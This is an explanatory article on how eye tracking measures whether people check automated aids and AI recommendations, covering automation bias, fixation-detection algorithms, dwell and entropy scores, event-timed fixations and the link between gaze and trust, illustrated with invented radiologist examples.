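# Eye Tracking as a Measure of How People Check Automated Displays and AI Outputs

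## What checking an automated aid means, and how eye tracking records it

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Researchers who study how people work with machines use it to find out whether someone checks an automated system's output before acting on it. For example, a radiologist's screen might show an AI system's recommendation on the left, "probable nodule, right upper lobe", and the chest X-ray it analysed on the right. She has to accept or reject the finding, with forty more X-rays waiting. She can read the recommendation and click "accept", or she can find the upper lobe on the X-ray and judge for herself whether the pale spot is a nodule or just a rib crossing a blood vessel.

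The AI system in this scene is an automated aid, meaning any system that gives a person a diagnosis, an alert, a mark or a recommendation. Automated aids also include systems that aren't AI, such as cockpit warning lights, and much of the research is older than modern machine learning. The X-ray is the raw data, meaning the evidence someone can use to check the recommendation. For a cockpit alert, the raw data are the instrument readings, and for a chatbot's answer, they are any sources it cites. Verification, or checking, means comparing the recommendation with the raw data before accepting or rejecting it. Rereading the recommendation or asking the same system whether it is sure doesn't count.

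People who don't check an automated aid risk two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that is visible on the X-ray because the AI system did not mark it. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong. For example, the system marks a crossing rib as a nodule, and the radiologist sends a healthy patient for a CT scan.

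Both errors are easy to produce in a laboratory. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid, a message panel that announced events and recommended which button to press. The panel failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

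The panel also gave six wrong instructions, and the gauges or the map contradicted each one. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid can't explain why they followed the wrong ones. Still, the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Following a good aid improves performance on average but leads to errors in the few cases where the aid fails.

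Studies in medicine show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, participants missed errors the software had not flagged and acted on clinically wrong alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

People often confuse complacency with these errors. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires. It describes how someone watches, whatever the outcome, so a pilot can be complacent for a whole flight and make no error because nothing went wrong with the automation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Skitka's students had such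 a competing task, since the joystick task never stopped and needed most of their attention.

### Why the final decision cannot show checking

Suppose a radiologist clicks "accept" on an AI's recommendation to mark a nodule, and the nodule is real. The hospital's database records the same correct decision whether she studied the X-ray for twenty seconds or never looked at it. Other outcomes are hardly clearer evidence of whether she checked. She may reject a wrong recommendation because she distrusts the system in general, or accept one after examining the X-ray but misreading it.

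The more accurate the aid, the harder it is to tell from people's answers whether they checked it. If an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reader who accepts every recommendation without checking and a reader who checks every one without error will give different answers in only five cases, and in ordinary work nobody knows in advance which five those are. An experimenter can add more wrong recommendations, but that changes the behavior being studied. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in their review of earlier work that people are more prone to complacency with highly reliable systems.

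Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. They point out that agreement with an AI system does not show how the person behaved or how the advice influenced them. Most of the studies asked people to decide in steps, typically answering once before the advice and again after it. This design gives better evidence of influence, because a changed answer suggests that the advice had some effect, but it can't show whether the person went back to the evidence before changing the answer.

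A student who followed one of the wrong instructions in Skitka's study may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked, noticed the conflict, and followed the panel anyway. Skitka treats these as competing explanations of commission errors, and the button presses are consistent with both. The two problems would also need different remedies. If people never look, a designer might move the gauges next to the message, but that would do nothing for people who look and then discount the reading.

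Logs of what people type or click come a little closer to recording checking, but they have gaps too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI classifier to sort the user's next message in 489,283 chatbot exchanges. Replies to checkable claims were labelled as accepting, checking (such as asking for a source) or challenging. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of those replies. But the logs don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. Someone who opened the cited page, found that it supported the answer and moved on to the next question would be labelled as accepting, even though they had checked the claim.

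Click logs can also overstate checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots and information search, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but people could keep relying on the chatbot even if they consulted other sources. Some checked the chatbot's information with the same chatbot. A click shows that a page was open, but not whether the person read the relevant line. Clicks also can't record checking on the radiologist's screen, where both halves are always visible.

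### Why people move their eyes

Eye tracking can help because human vision is sharp only in a very small area. The fovea, a patch of the retina dense with the cells that resolve detail, covers about the central two degrees of the visual field. *Perception and Action in Sports* gives the usual rule of thumb that this is the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. On a screen sixty centimetres away, it is roughly two centimetres across. Vision gets steadily blurrier outside this area, so people have to turn the fovea towards another part of the screen to see it in detail.

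People do this with saccades, which are fast jumps of the eye. Between saccades come fixations, pauses in which the eye stays nearly still and takes in detail. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that people typically make about three saccades a second, each lasting 20 to 50 milliseconds, with fixations of 200 to 300 milliseconds in between. Vision is largely suppressed during a saccade. In ten seconds at her screen, the radiologist therefore makes about thirty fixations, and nearly all the detail she gets from the X-ray comes from the fixations that land on it.

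People can also use what they see outside the fovea. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) cites classic experiments in which figure skaters, discus throwers and slalom skiers suffered more from losing their peripheral vision than their central vision. A radiologist may well notice a bright red box at the edge of her view without fixating it. But people with normal vision can't read without moving their eyes. So how strong the evidence from a missing fixation is depends on what there was to see. If the radiologist never looked anywhere near a faint spot two millimetres wide, that is strong evidence that she did not examine it, whereas never looking straight at a flashing alarm is weak evidence that she missed it.

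### How a camera works out where someone is looking

Most modern eye trackers are video cameras with an infrared lamp. Felßberg and Strazdas (2025), who built a robotic eye to test one of these trackers, explain the principle in *RELAY*. The lamp shines on the eye from slightly to the side of the camera. Little of the light that enters the pupil comes back to the camera, so the pupil shows up as a dark disc. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects the lamp as a small bright dot. When the person looks straight at the tracker, the centre of the disc and the dot are close together. As the eye turns away, the pupil moves across the camera image while the dot stays almost where it was, so the distance between them grows.

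The tracker uses the dot to distinguish a turn of the eye from a shift of the head. If it followed only the pupil, it could not tell them apart, and the person would need a chin rest. When the head shifts slightly, the pupil and dot move together, so the distance between them changes little. Large head movements still make the recording less accurate.

A distance in a camera image is not yet a place on a screen. The next step, which Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, describe, is a formula that turns one into the other. Some trackers use a geometric model of the eye. Others use a plain second-order equation. If *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical distances between pupil centre and dot, the horizontal position on the screen is

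$$x = a_0 + a_1u + a_2v + a_3u^2 + a_4v^2 + a_5uv$$

and a second equation of the same form gives the vertical position. The six numbers $a_0$ to $a_5$ differ from person to person, because eyes differ in shape. Calibration finds them. The person looks at a series of markers whose positions the software already knows, often nine of them, and the software picks the numbers that bring its estimates closest to the markers. Then comes validation: the person looks at markers again, and the average distance between each marker and the recorded gaze position is the tracker's error, usually around half a degree.

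A common laboratory model, the EyeLink 1000 Plus, can record eye position a thousand times a second. Software then groups these positions into fixations and saccades, using rules that someone has to choose. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, quote one published rule that detects saccades using thresholds for speed (30 degrees per second), acceleration and distance. Different settings can give different numbers and lengths of fixations from the same recording. Published definitions of the terms also differ. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, a survey of 124 researchers, lists one definition of a fixation as a period when the eye is relatively still and another as a pause over an informative region. The second definition already assumes something about what the person is doing.

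The radiologist's timeline might show four fixations on the words "probable nodule, right upper lobe", one on the "accept" button and none on the X-ray. Or it might show a look at the words, a dozen fixations around the upper lobe on the X-ray, a glance back at the words and then one at the button. The database entry is the same in both cases, but verification is possible in the second and unlikely in the first.

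### Four views of what gaze shows

Researchers disagree about how much more they can infer from such a timeline. The most confident view is that gaze shows how much people check an aid, and therefore how much they trust it, because people who trust an aid look less at the evidence that could expose its mistakes. Merritt and colleagues summarise studies in which operators who missed automation errors had indeed looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

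Critics of that reading object that a count of glances means little without a standard for how much checking the task needs. If an aid is nearly always right and other work is pressing, looking at it rarely may be sensible.

A person can also fixate a gauge without registering its value. Complacency persisted even when experimenters moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it.

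The last view is that eye trackers may be too coarse to distinguish neighbouring items on a crowded screen and too expensive for what they deliver. Hessels and colleagues, who work with eye trackers professionally, advise researchers not to use one in any study that can do without it.

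## How gaze recordings become scores for checking

An eye tracker that records 1,000 times a second produces 6,000 pairs of screen coordinates while the radiologist spends six seconds on one recommendation. Software groups these coordinates into fixations, and then the fixations into dwells. A dwell is one continuous visit to an area of interest, a region the researcher has outlined, such as the X-ray. Researchers calculate most of their scores from dwells. They make choices at each stage, and some of these choices can make a person who checked look like one who didn't.

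### From positions to fixations

Two simple rules for finding fixations remain common, and Salvucci and Goldberg, in *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols* (2000), set out both step by step. The velocity-threshold rule relies on the fact that saccades are fast. For each position, the program calculates the speed of the move to the next one. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances moved and $\Delta t$ is the time between the two recordings, the speed is

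$$v = \frac{\sqrt{(\Delta x)^2 + (\Delta y)^2}}{\Delta t}$$

The program assigns a recorded position to a fixation if the gaze speed there is below a threshold, typically between 20 and 40 degrees per second, and to a saccade otherwise. It then joins consecutive fixation positions into one fixation and stores its average position, start time and duration.

The dispersion-threshold rule relies instead on the fact that positions within a fixation lie close together. The program takes a short stretch of the recording, usually 100 to 200 milliseconds, and measures how far the positions in it spread:

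$$D = [\max(x) - \min(x)] + [\max(y) - \min(y)]$$

If the spread *D* is above a threshold, typically half a degree to one degree, the program moves the stretch along by one position and tries again. Otherwise, it lengthens the stretch until *D* exceeds the threshold, then stores all but the last position as one fixation.

Suppose the radiologist looks at the pale spot and then shifts her gaze 0.7 degrees sideways to the edge of the rib. The program records two fixations if its dispersion threshold is half a degree, but one long fixation if the threshold is one degree. Raising a velocity threshold has a similar effect, because the program fails to detect small, slow saccades and merges the fixations on either side.

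Lowering a velocity threshold too far causes a different problem. At a thousand samples a second, a threshold of 30 degrees per second equals a movement of only 0.03 degrees between samples, so slight jitter can be mistaken for a saccade. Orioma, Krivan and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based methods*, added artificial jitter to good recordings from 15 people. With the velocity threshold held fixed, the median fixation fell from 619 milliseconds to 1 millisecond once the jitter reached five pixels. Five pixels was a stress test, but jitter of one or two pixels is plausible in good recordings, and at two pixels no fixation lasted 200 milliseconds. Software that averages the speed over several samples is less affected.

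Neither rule is better on all recordings. Nir and Deouell (2026), in *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, compared seven detection programs with experts' hand-assigned labels. In one set of recordings, the velocity rule found 92% of the fixation starts that an expert had marked, and the dispersion rule found 39%. On recordings from another tracker, with the same settings, the dispersion rule did better on most measures. Part of the problem is that no single threshold fits all fixations. In the first set, 28% of the hand-labelled fixations included a moment when the eye moved faster than the velocity threshold of 45 degrees per second.

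Cleaning up the output of one of these rules can matter more than the choice of rule. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, ran seven algorithms on the same recordings of people looking at photographs. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1, the algorithms agreed at 0.47 on average. The researchers then merged fixations separated by a saccade of less than one degree and deleted any remaining fixation shorter than 60 milliseconds, and agreement rose to 0.93. The same clean-up didn't work on very noisy recordings, where most of the algorithms still produced many tiny fixations.

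These clean-up settings vary a lot, and many papers don't report them. Hooge and colleagues found published minimum fixation durations ranging from 40 to 230 milliseconds. Suppose the radiologist reads the recommendation, glances at the X-ray for 200 milliseconds, and goes back to the recommendation. A 60-millisecond minimum keeps the glance in the data, but a 230-millisecond minimum removes it, so she appears never to have looked away from the recommendation. The glance may be too short to judge a nodule, but researchers should decide that openly rather than leave it to a default setting.

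As a safeguard, researchers can run the analysis with many thresholds to see whether the result holds, as *Estimation of the Cyclopean Eye from Binocular Free Visual Explorations* (2026) did with dispersion thresholds from 5 to 50 pixels. They can also plot the fixations over the raw recording and inspect them, which *Introducing the kollaR package* recommends doing for several stretches of data.

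### From fixations to dwells and simple scores

*Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014), a review of some sixty years of research on pilots, distinguishes fixations from dwells, although people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. A fixation is a physical event, whereas a dwell is a run of one or more consecutive fixations on the same area, so it depends on how the researcher drew that area's boundaries. If a threshold splits one long fixation on the X-ray into two, the fixation count rises, but there is still one dwell of about the same length. Scores based on dwells are therefore less sensitive to the threshold, as long as the software doesn't delete whole visits to an area.

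An invented example shows how the scores work. Two radiologists, Maya and Tom, each spend six seconds on the same case. Call the AI's recommendation A, the raw data (the X-ray) R, and everything else on the screen O. Maya's dwells run

A R A O R A R O

and Tom's run

A R O.

Both spend 2.4 seconds on A, 3.0 on R and 0.6 on O, excluding the short saccades in between. Each of Maya's visits to A lasts 0.8 seconds, and each of her visits to R lasts one second.

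The *fixation count* is the number of fixations in an area. At about three fixations a second, Maya and Tom each make about nine on the X-ray. *Dwell share* is the time in an area, $T_i$, as a percentage of the time in all areas together:

$$s_i = 100 \times \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}$$

Both radiologists look at the recommendation for 40% of their viewing time, the X-ray for 50% and the rest for 10%. Some researchers divide by the whole length of the task instead, which gives lower shares whenever people blink or look away from the screen.

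These two scores can show that someone hardly looked at the raw data, but they can't distinguish Maya from Tom. A low dwell share also doesn't always mean less checking. According to Glaholt, expert pilots tend to make shorter dwells than novices, probably because they need less time to read an instrument. An experienced radiologist might settle the question of the crossing rib in one second, while a trainee looks at it for five.

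*Time to first fixation* is how long a person takes to first look at an area, measured here from the moment the case appears. Maya reaches the X-ray after 0.8 seconds and Tom after 2.4. Maya's early look may mean that she wanted to see the evidence before the recommendation could sway her, or only that the X-ray is large and bright. People who never look at the X-ray have no time to first fixation. If a researcher leaves them out of the average, a group in which half the people never checked can seem quick to check.

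*Revisits* are the dwells on an area after the first one. Maya revisits the X-ray twice, and Tom doesn't revisit it. She may be going back to test a doubt, or because she forgot what she saw.

The *cross-check count* comes closest to the definition of verification, because it requires both the recommendation and the raw data. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of transitions from area *i* to area *j*, then

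$$C = n_{AR} + n_{RA}$$

Four of Maya's seven transitions are cross-checks, two from A to R and two from R to A. One of Tom's two transitions is a cross-check.

The idea goes back to Fitts and colleagues, who filmed pilots' eyes in flight around 1950 to work out how to arrange cockpit instruments. As Glaholt describes, they counted the moves between two instruments in both directions and divided by the pilot's total transitions. The result was the pair's "link value", and instruments with a high link value belonged next to each other. The link value is useful for arranging a panel but works badly as a score for checking, because dividing by all transitions hides how often a person went back and forth. Maya's link value between A and R is 4/7, or 57%, and Tom's is 1/2, or 50%, although Maya went back and forth four times as often.

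The plain count also tends to grow with the time people spend, so a fair comparison needs equal times or a rate per minute. Tom may have made a good check despite his low count. He read "probable nodule, right upper lobe", five words that are easy to remember, and kept them in mind while he studied the X-ray for three seconds without a break. A person comparing a page of figures with a long AI summary can't hold it all in memory and would need many cross-checks. The count can also be wrong if the tracker places a fixation on the wrong side of a boundary.

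### Measuring how predictable the gaze is

A transition matrix records more than the cross-checks. It lists every kind of move between areas. To build one, researchers count the moves from each area to each other area, then divide each row by its total, so that each entry gives the probability of looking at *j* next when the person is now looking at *i*:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

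Maya's matrix, with the number of moves and then the probability, is:

| From | To A | To R | To O |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommendation) | – | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.33) |
| R (X-ray) | 2 (0.67) | – | 1 (0.33) |
| O (other) | 0 (0) | 1 (1.00) | – |

Researchers often reduce this matrix to one number, *gaze transition entropy*, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

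$$H_t = -\sum_i w_i \sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

The inner sum gives the unpredictability of one row. It is 0 bits if the person always goes to the same place next and 1 bit if two places are equally likely. For Maya's rows A and R, with odds of two to one, it is 0.918 bits, and for row O it is 0, because she left O only once. The weights $w_i$ set how much each row counts. Three of her seven transitions leave A, three leave R and one leaves O, so

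$$H_t = \tfrac{3}{7}(0.918) + \tfrac{3}{7}(0.918) + \tfrac{1}{7}(0) = 0.79 \text{ bits}$$

With three areas and no moves from an area to itself, the highest possible score is 1 bit. Tom's score is 0 because each time he left a given area, he looked at the same one next.

*Stationary entropy* leaves out the order altogether and measures how evenly a person's looks are spread over the areas. If $p_i$ is the share of looking that goes to area *i*, then

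$$H_s = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Maya and Tom both have shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so they both score 1.36 bits. The maximum for three areas is 1.58 bits. *Gaze Transition Entropy* (Krejtz, Vilaro and colleagues, 2015) describes gaze as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Many later studies calculate both kinds of entropy.

| Score | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
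| Fixations on the X-ray | about 9 | about 9 |
| Dwell share of the X-ray | 50% | 50% |
| Time to first fixation on the X-ray | 0.8 s | 2.4 s |
| Revisits to the X-ray | 2 | 0 |
| Cross-check count | 4 | 1 |
| Stationary entropy | 1.36 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Transition entropy | 0.79 bits | 0 bits |

Transition entropy is not a reliable score for checking, although this table might suggest that it is. A hypothetical third radiologist, Lena, keeps glancing at the clock, and her dwells run A O A R O A O R. This is Maya's sequence with R and O swapped, so the entropy is again 0.79 bits, yet Lena made only one cross-check. The scores match because the formula doesn't account for which area holds the evidence. A hypothetical fourth radiologist, Ivan, repeatedly compares the recommendation with the X-ray, and his dwells run A R A R A R A R. He makes seven cross-checks, the most possible with eight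 dwells, but scores 0 bits, the same as Tom, because his next look is always predictable.

High entropy may come from thorough comparison or from aimless scanning. Someone who checks a cockpit alert against four gauges in an order that depends on the readings will score high, and so will someone whose eyes wander over the panel while they think about something else. A pilot who checks the same gauges in a fixed order will score low. Entropy can show that the pattern of looking changed between two conditions, but to find out whether checking changed, a researcher has to look at which moves in the matrix became more or less common.

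Studies also calculate transition entropy in different ways. The cockpit study *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* weighted the rows by the number of dwells on each area, which would give Maya 0.69 bits instead of 0.79. A study of rock climbers, *Action capability constrains visuo‐motor complexity during planning and performance in on‐sight climbing*, weighted them by fixation time, which would give her 0.83. Counting moves between fixations rather than dwells changes the score more. Most fixations on the X-ray are followed by another fixation on the X-ray, so the diagonal of the matrix is no longer empty. With nine fixations on the X-ray, seven on the recommendation and two elsewhere, Maya's score rises to about 1.22 bits and Tom's from 0 to about 0.51. Entropies from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state how they counted.

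Seven transitions are also far too few for a stable estimate. Anyone who leaves an area only once gets a zero for that row, even if their moves from it might have varied with more time. Drawing more areas makes this worse, because three areas allow six kinds of move and eight areas allow 56. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* warns that the resulting empty cells destabilize the estimate. *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* divided the scene into 216 cells and couldn't calculate meaningful values for some participants in phases when they barely moved their eyes. A statistical correction for small samples, like the one in *Beyond the first glance*, helps somewhat. For a radiologist who spends six seconds on a case, pooling many cases before calculating anything would be better.

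### Entropy in a simulation with three tasks

In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) tested how both kinds of entropy respond to workload. They reanalysed an experiment with 40 students, excluding one who made too many errors. The students did three tasks at once in a NASA-style flight simulation: keeping a moving target inside a square with a joystick, watching four gauges for malfunctions, and retuning a radio when they heard a message. An automated aid turned on a red light when it detected a gauge malfunction. In each session, it gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms.

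Each student did one 20-minute session with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking, in which the target moved about twice as fast. About half the students received four radio messages per session, and the rest received 16. The researchers outlined three areas of interest, one for each task.

Difficult tracking made the students' eye movements more predictable. Mean transition entropy was 0.19 bits, compared with 0.23 when tracking was easy, and stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58. The matrices show that this was because students were less likely to look away from the target when tracking was difficult. More radio messages made eye movements less predictable. Transition entropy was 0.22 bits with 16 messages and 0.19 with four, although the evidence for this difference was much weaker. Stationary entropy also rose, but the paper reports the same two means as for tracking difficulty,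 0.72 and 0.58. This may be a mistake, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Cui and colleagues think the students with more messages had learned to monitor the radio in advance, and were not just reacting to each message. One reason they give is that 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each are too few to affect a whole session, but those messages take up six of the twenty minutes. They also argue that reacting to messages would have made the gaze more predictable. But the formula uses only the area the student was looking at before, which doesn't predict a look prompted by the sound of a message. If messages arrive at random and pull the eyes away from whichever task the student is doing, transition entropy should go up, so simple reaction remains a good explanation.

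For checking, how the researchers drew the areas matters more. One area covered the whole gauge-monitoring task, including both the aid's warning light and the gauges that could confirm it. When a student saw the red light and looked down at the gauges, that look did not count as a transition between areas, so the score left out the most important eye movement for verification. The experiment shows that entropy responds to how people divide their gaze between tasks, which is different from how often they check an aid.

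Older cockpit studies don't agree on the direction either. Glaholt cites one in which entropy rose steadily with mental workload and two in which it rose after an instrument failed. But entropy per second, calculated by dividing entropy by the sequence's duration, fell with workload. This rate rose as novices trained, until it matched that of experts. So a rise in one of these scores can accompany overload, an emergency or growing skill. Shiferaw, Downey and Crewther (2019) acknowledge in *A review of gaze entropy as a measure of visual scanning efficiency* that it is unclear which aspects of scanning entropy measures. Whether entropy is also related to trust in an aid is a separate question.

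### Timing fixations to an event

All the scores so far, except time to first fixation, add up what a person did over a whole task. With some aids, though, the person needs to look at the right moment. An airliner's autothrottle, which controls engine power, can change to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it stops managing the airspeed. A small text display shows the change. If nobody notices, the aircraft can slow down dangerously while the crew believes the automation is still controlling the airspeed.

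Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, use this case to explain what they call event-triggered fixations. The researcher checks whether the pilot fixated the mode display after it changed to HOLD, rather than measuring what percentage of the flight the pilot spent looking at it. To do this, the researcher notes the time of the change, chooses a window, say ten seconds, and records whether a fixation landed on the display within it and how long the pilot took.

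Suppose two pilots each spend 12 seconds of a ten-minute approach looking at the mode display, a dwell share of 2%. One looks at it two seconds after the mode changes, while the other looks only before the change. Only the first could have read the new mode, but dwell share doesn't distinguish between them. Averaging over a group hides even more, because twenty pilots can have a mean of 2% even if five of them never looked at the display.

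Mumaw and Billman also describe a related score, neglect latency, the time between one look at an area and the next. It can reveal a long gap in someone's monitoring even if their total looking time is normal. The acceptable gap depends on the phase of flight, since pilots need to look more often when readings change quickly.

The same approach works for an AI's recommendation, using the times when the recommendation appears and when the person accepts it. Verification has to happen before they accept. If Tom had pressed a key to accept after two seconds, his three seconds on the X-ray would all have come after the decision, but his dwell share would still be 50% and his cross-check count would still be one. Looks at the X-ray before the recommendation appears also need separate treatment, because a radiologist who has already studied the image and formed an opinion may need only a quick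 look at the AI's words to compare them with what she remembers.

Researchers have used timed fixations in this way in flight simulators. Glaholt describes a study by Björklund and Alfredson that recorded whether pilots looked at the indicator after the automation changed mode. In that study, captains and first officers differed in how likely they were to look.

The length of the window must be chosen carefully because a fixation can fall inside it by chance. A pilot who habitually glances at the mode display every eight seconds will always look at it within ten seconds of a change, whether or not the change prompted the glance. Comparing the result with ten-second windows in which nothing changed shows how much of the looking was a response to the change. A habitual glance may still be as good a check as a prompted one, provided the pilot reads the display.

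## The view that gaze shows trust and checking

A timed fixation shows that a pilot looked at the mode display after the mode changed. Researchers who are most confident in eye tracking also want to infer from a recording whether the person checked the aid and how much they trust it. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people who supervise automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A camera can't record an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from behavior.

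On this view, people attend to what they look at. Someone who looks at the raw data is attending to the evidence that could expose a mistake by the aid, and people make that effort mainly when they think a mistake is reasonably likely. So if a radiologist looks at the X-rays less and less over several weeks, she has probably come to trust the AI system.

An eye tracker records where she looks all day without interrupting her. A questionnaire after every X-ray would disrupt her work and might prompt her to check more, and a questionnaire at the end of the day would give only one answer for a hundred decisions.

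### From the eyes to attention

In their 1980 theory of reading, Just and Carpenter proposed the eye-mind assumption, which holds that readers look at a word for as long as they are processing it, so the length of a fixation measures processing time. Researchers now apply a looser version to displays of all kinds. *Eye tracking in human factors*, a guide from the eye-tracker manufacturer Tobii, says the technology is valuable because what people look at is closely related to what they are paying attention to at that moment.

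The looser version is plausible for the radiologist's task. She can't judge a faint spot without looking directly at it, and she has little reason to keep looking at it while she thinks about something else. People sometimes look at a thing without taking it in, but the view only requires this to be the exception.

Attention is also central to the best-known theory of why people fail to catch an aid's mistakes. Researchers had usually studied complacency separately from automation bias, the tendency to give an aid's advice too much weight in a decision. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, combined the two in one model where both depend on how people divide their limited attention. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation together determine how much attention the person gives the raw data.

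In this account, an operator who has a reliable aid and other work to do shifts attention from the raw data to that work. The aid is usually right, so usually nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to check even less. If the aid then fails to flag a problem, the operator hasn't looked at the evidence that would have revealed it and makes an omission error. If the aid recommends the wrong action, the operator hasn't seen the contradicting evidence and makes a commission error.

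If automation bias comes from withdrawing attention, it should be visible in an eye-tracking recording before anything goes wrong, and a supervisor could spot it without waiting for the aid to fail. Eye movements would look normal if the bias were purely a matter of poor judgment, because people might examine all the evidence and then decide badly.

### Controllers with a conflict detection aid

Air traffic controllers are a good test of this account because they are experts at the task the aid takes over. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions. An aid warned them of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. The raw data were the aircraft shown on the controllers' display.

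In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

Lack of skill can't explain that result, because controllers without the aid had the same skills and did better. The aid must have changed how the controllers looked for conflicts or how they interpreted what they saw. Gaze data can help separate these explanations. Merritt and colleagues summarize studies in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated process, which fits the first explanation. But some controllers may have looked at both aircraft and concluded that there was no conflict because the aid hadn't flagged one.

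The result also rests on one particular conflict. An aid that failed often would soon lose its users' trust, so this is hard to avoid, but it means that each controller provides very little evidence about failures.

A later experiment fits the confident view less well. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) also found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, and that their performance suffered significantly when the aid was imperfect. There was a marginal trend towards worse performance with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms. Despite the differences in performance, they found no differences in trust ratings or in eye movements to freely maneuvering aircraft, though controllers may have changed how they looked at other things on the display.

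Real control rooms raise another difficulty. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tracked controllers' eyes in the field during a competence assessment. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between scanning for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts that the automation presents. A controller who carefully checks every conflict on the aid's list avoids commission errors by verifying its recommendations. But if this takes time away from the controller's own scanning, nobody is looking for the conflicts that the aid missed. Total time on the aircraft would be a poor way to tell the two activities apart, because both involve looking at aircraft.

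### Drivers who trust the car and watch it less

Research on self-driving cars provides more direct evidence on trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, reports that monitoring an automated system is associated with lower trust and higher distrust. It also cites Hergeth's suggestion that gaze measures trust more directly than many other behaviors do.

This suggestion comes from a driving-simulator experiment with 35 people. The car drove itself while they did another task that required looking away from the road. Participants who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less often, and those whose trust grew during the session tended to reduce their monitoring.

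The second finding is more useful. Some people look around more than others whatever they are doing, which could produce a link between trust and gaze across a group. But that difference can't easily explain why the same person's monitoring falls as their trust rises. Boredom or growing familiarity with the simulator could still affect both trust and monitoring.

Another driving study, *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, also measured the skin's electrical activity, which increases when people sweat slightly from stress or excitement. Participants who reported more trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task and had lower skin activity. Drivers may stop watching the road because they think the car is safe or because they are overloaded, and skin activity helps distinguish the two because it should be low only in the first case.

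Drivers who start out with high trust also spend less time watching the road than those with low trust, which suggests that the attitude comes before the behavior. But trust rises with experience in both groups, so measurements from a driver's first hour with a car may be of little use in predicting behavior in the tenth.

In most of these experiments, participants had a second task that competed with the road for their attention. A participant absorbed in that task will look at the road less, regardless of how much they trust the car. Events on the road also affect gaze. *Trust and visual focus in automated vehicles* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced drivers and found that trust rose in both groups over the session, while glances changed with driving conditions, particularly in response to critical events. When a driver looks up more often, a researcher needs to know whether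 the driver's trust fell or the driver was reacting to an event on the road.

### Does less looking mean more trust?

The evidence that people look less when they trust more is mixed across studies. Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) found a negative relation between trust and looking in only about half of 22 articles. The mixed results don't rule out a real relation, because small studies often miss one of modest size.

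Suppose the true correlation between trust and looking is −0.3, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative relation and 0 is none, and suppose each study tests 40 people. To find out how often such a study would detect the relation, a statistician first converts the correlation *r* into a quantity that behaves like a normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

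With *r* = −0.3 and *n* = 40, *z* is −0.31 and the standard error is 0.16. The expected result is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96, so only about 47% of the studies would report a significant relation. A real but modest relation would therefore produce a literature in which about half the articles find an effect. It would produce hardly any significant results in the opposite direction, so those would need a different explanation.

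A correlation of −0.3 would also be of little use for judging individuals. Differences in trust would account for 9% of the variation in how much people look (0.3² = 0.09), and the rest would come from workload, habit, skill and other influences on gaze.

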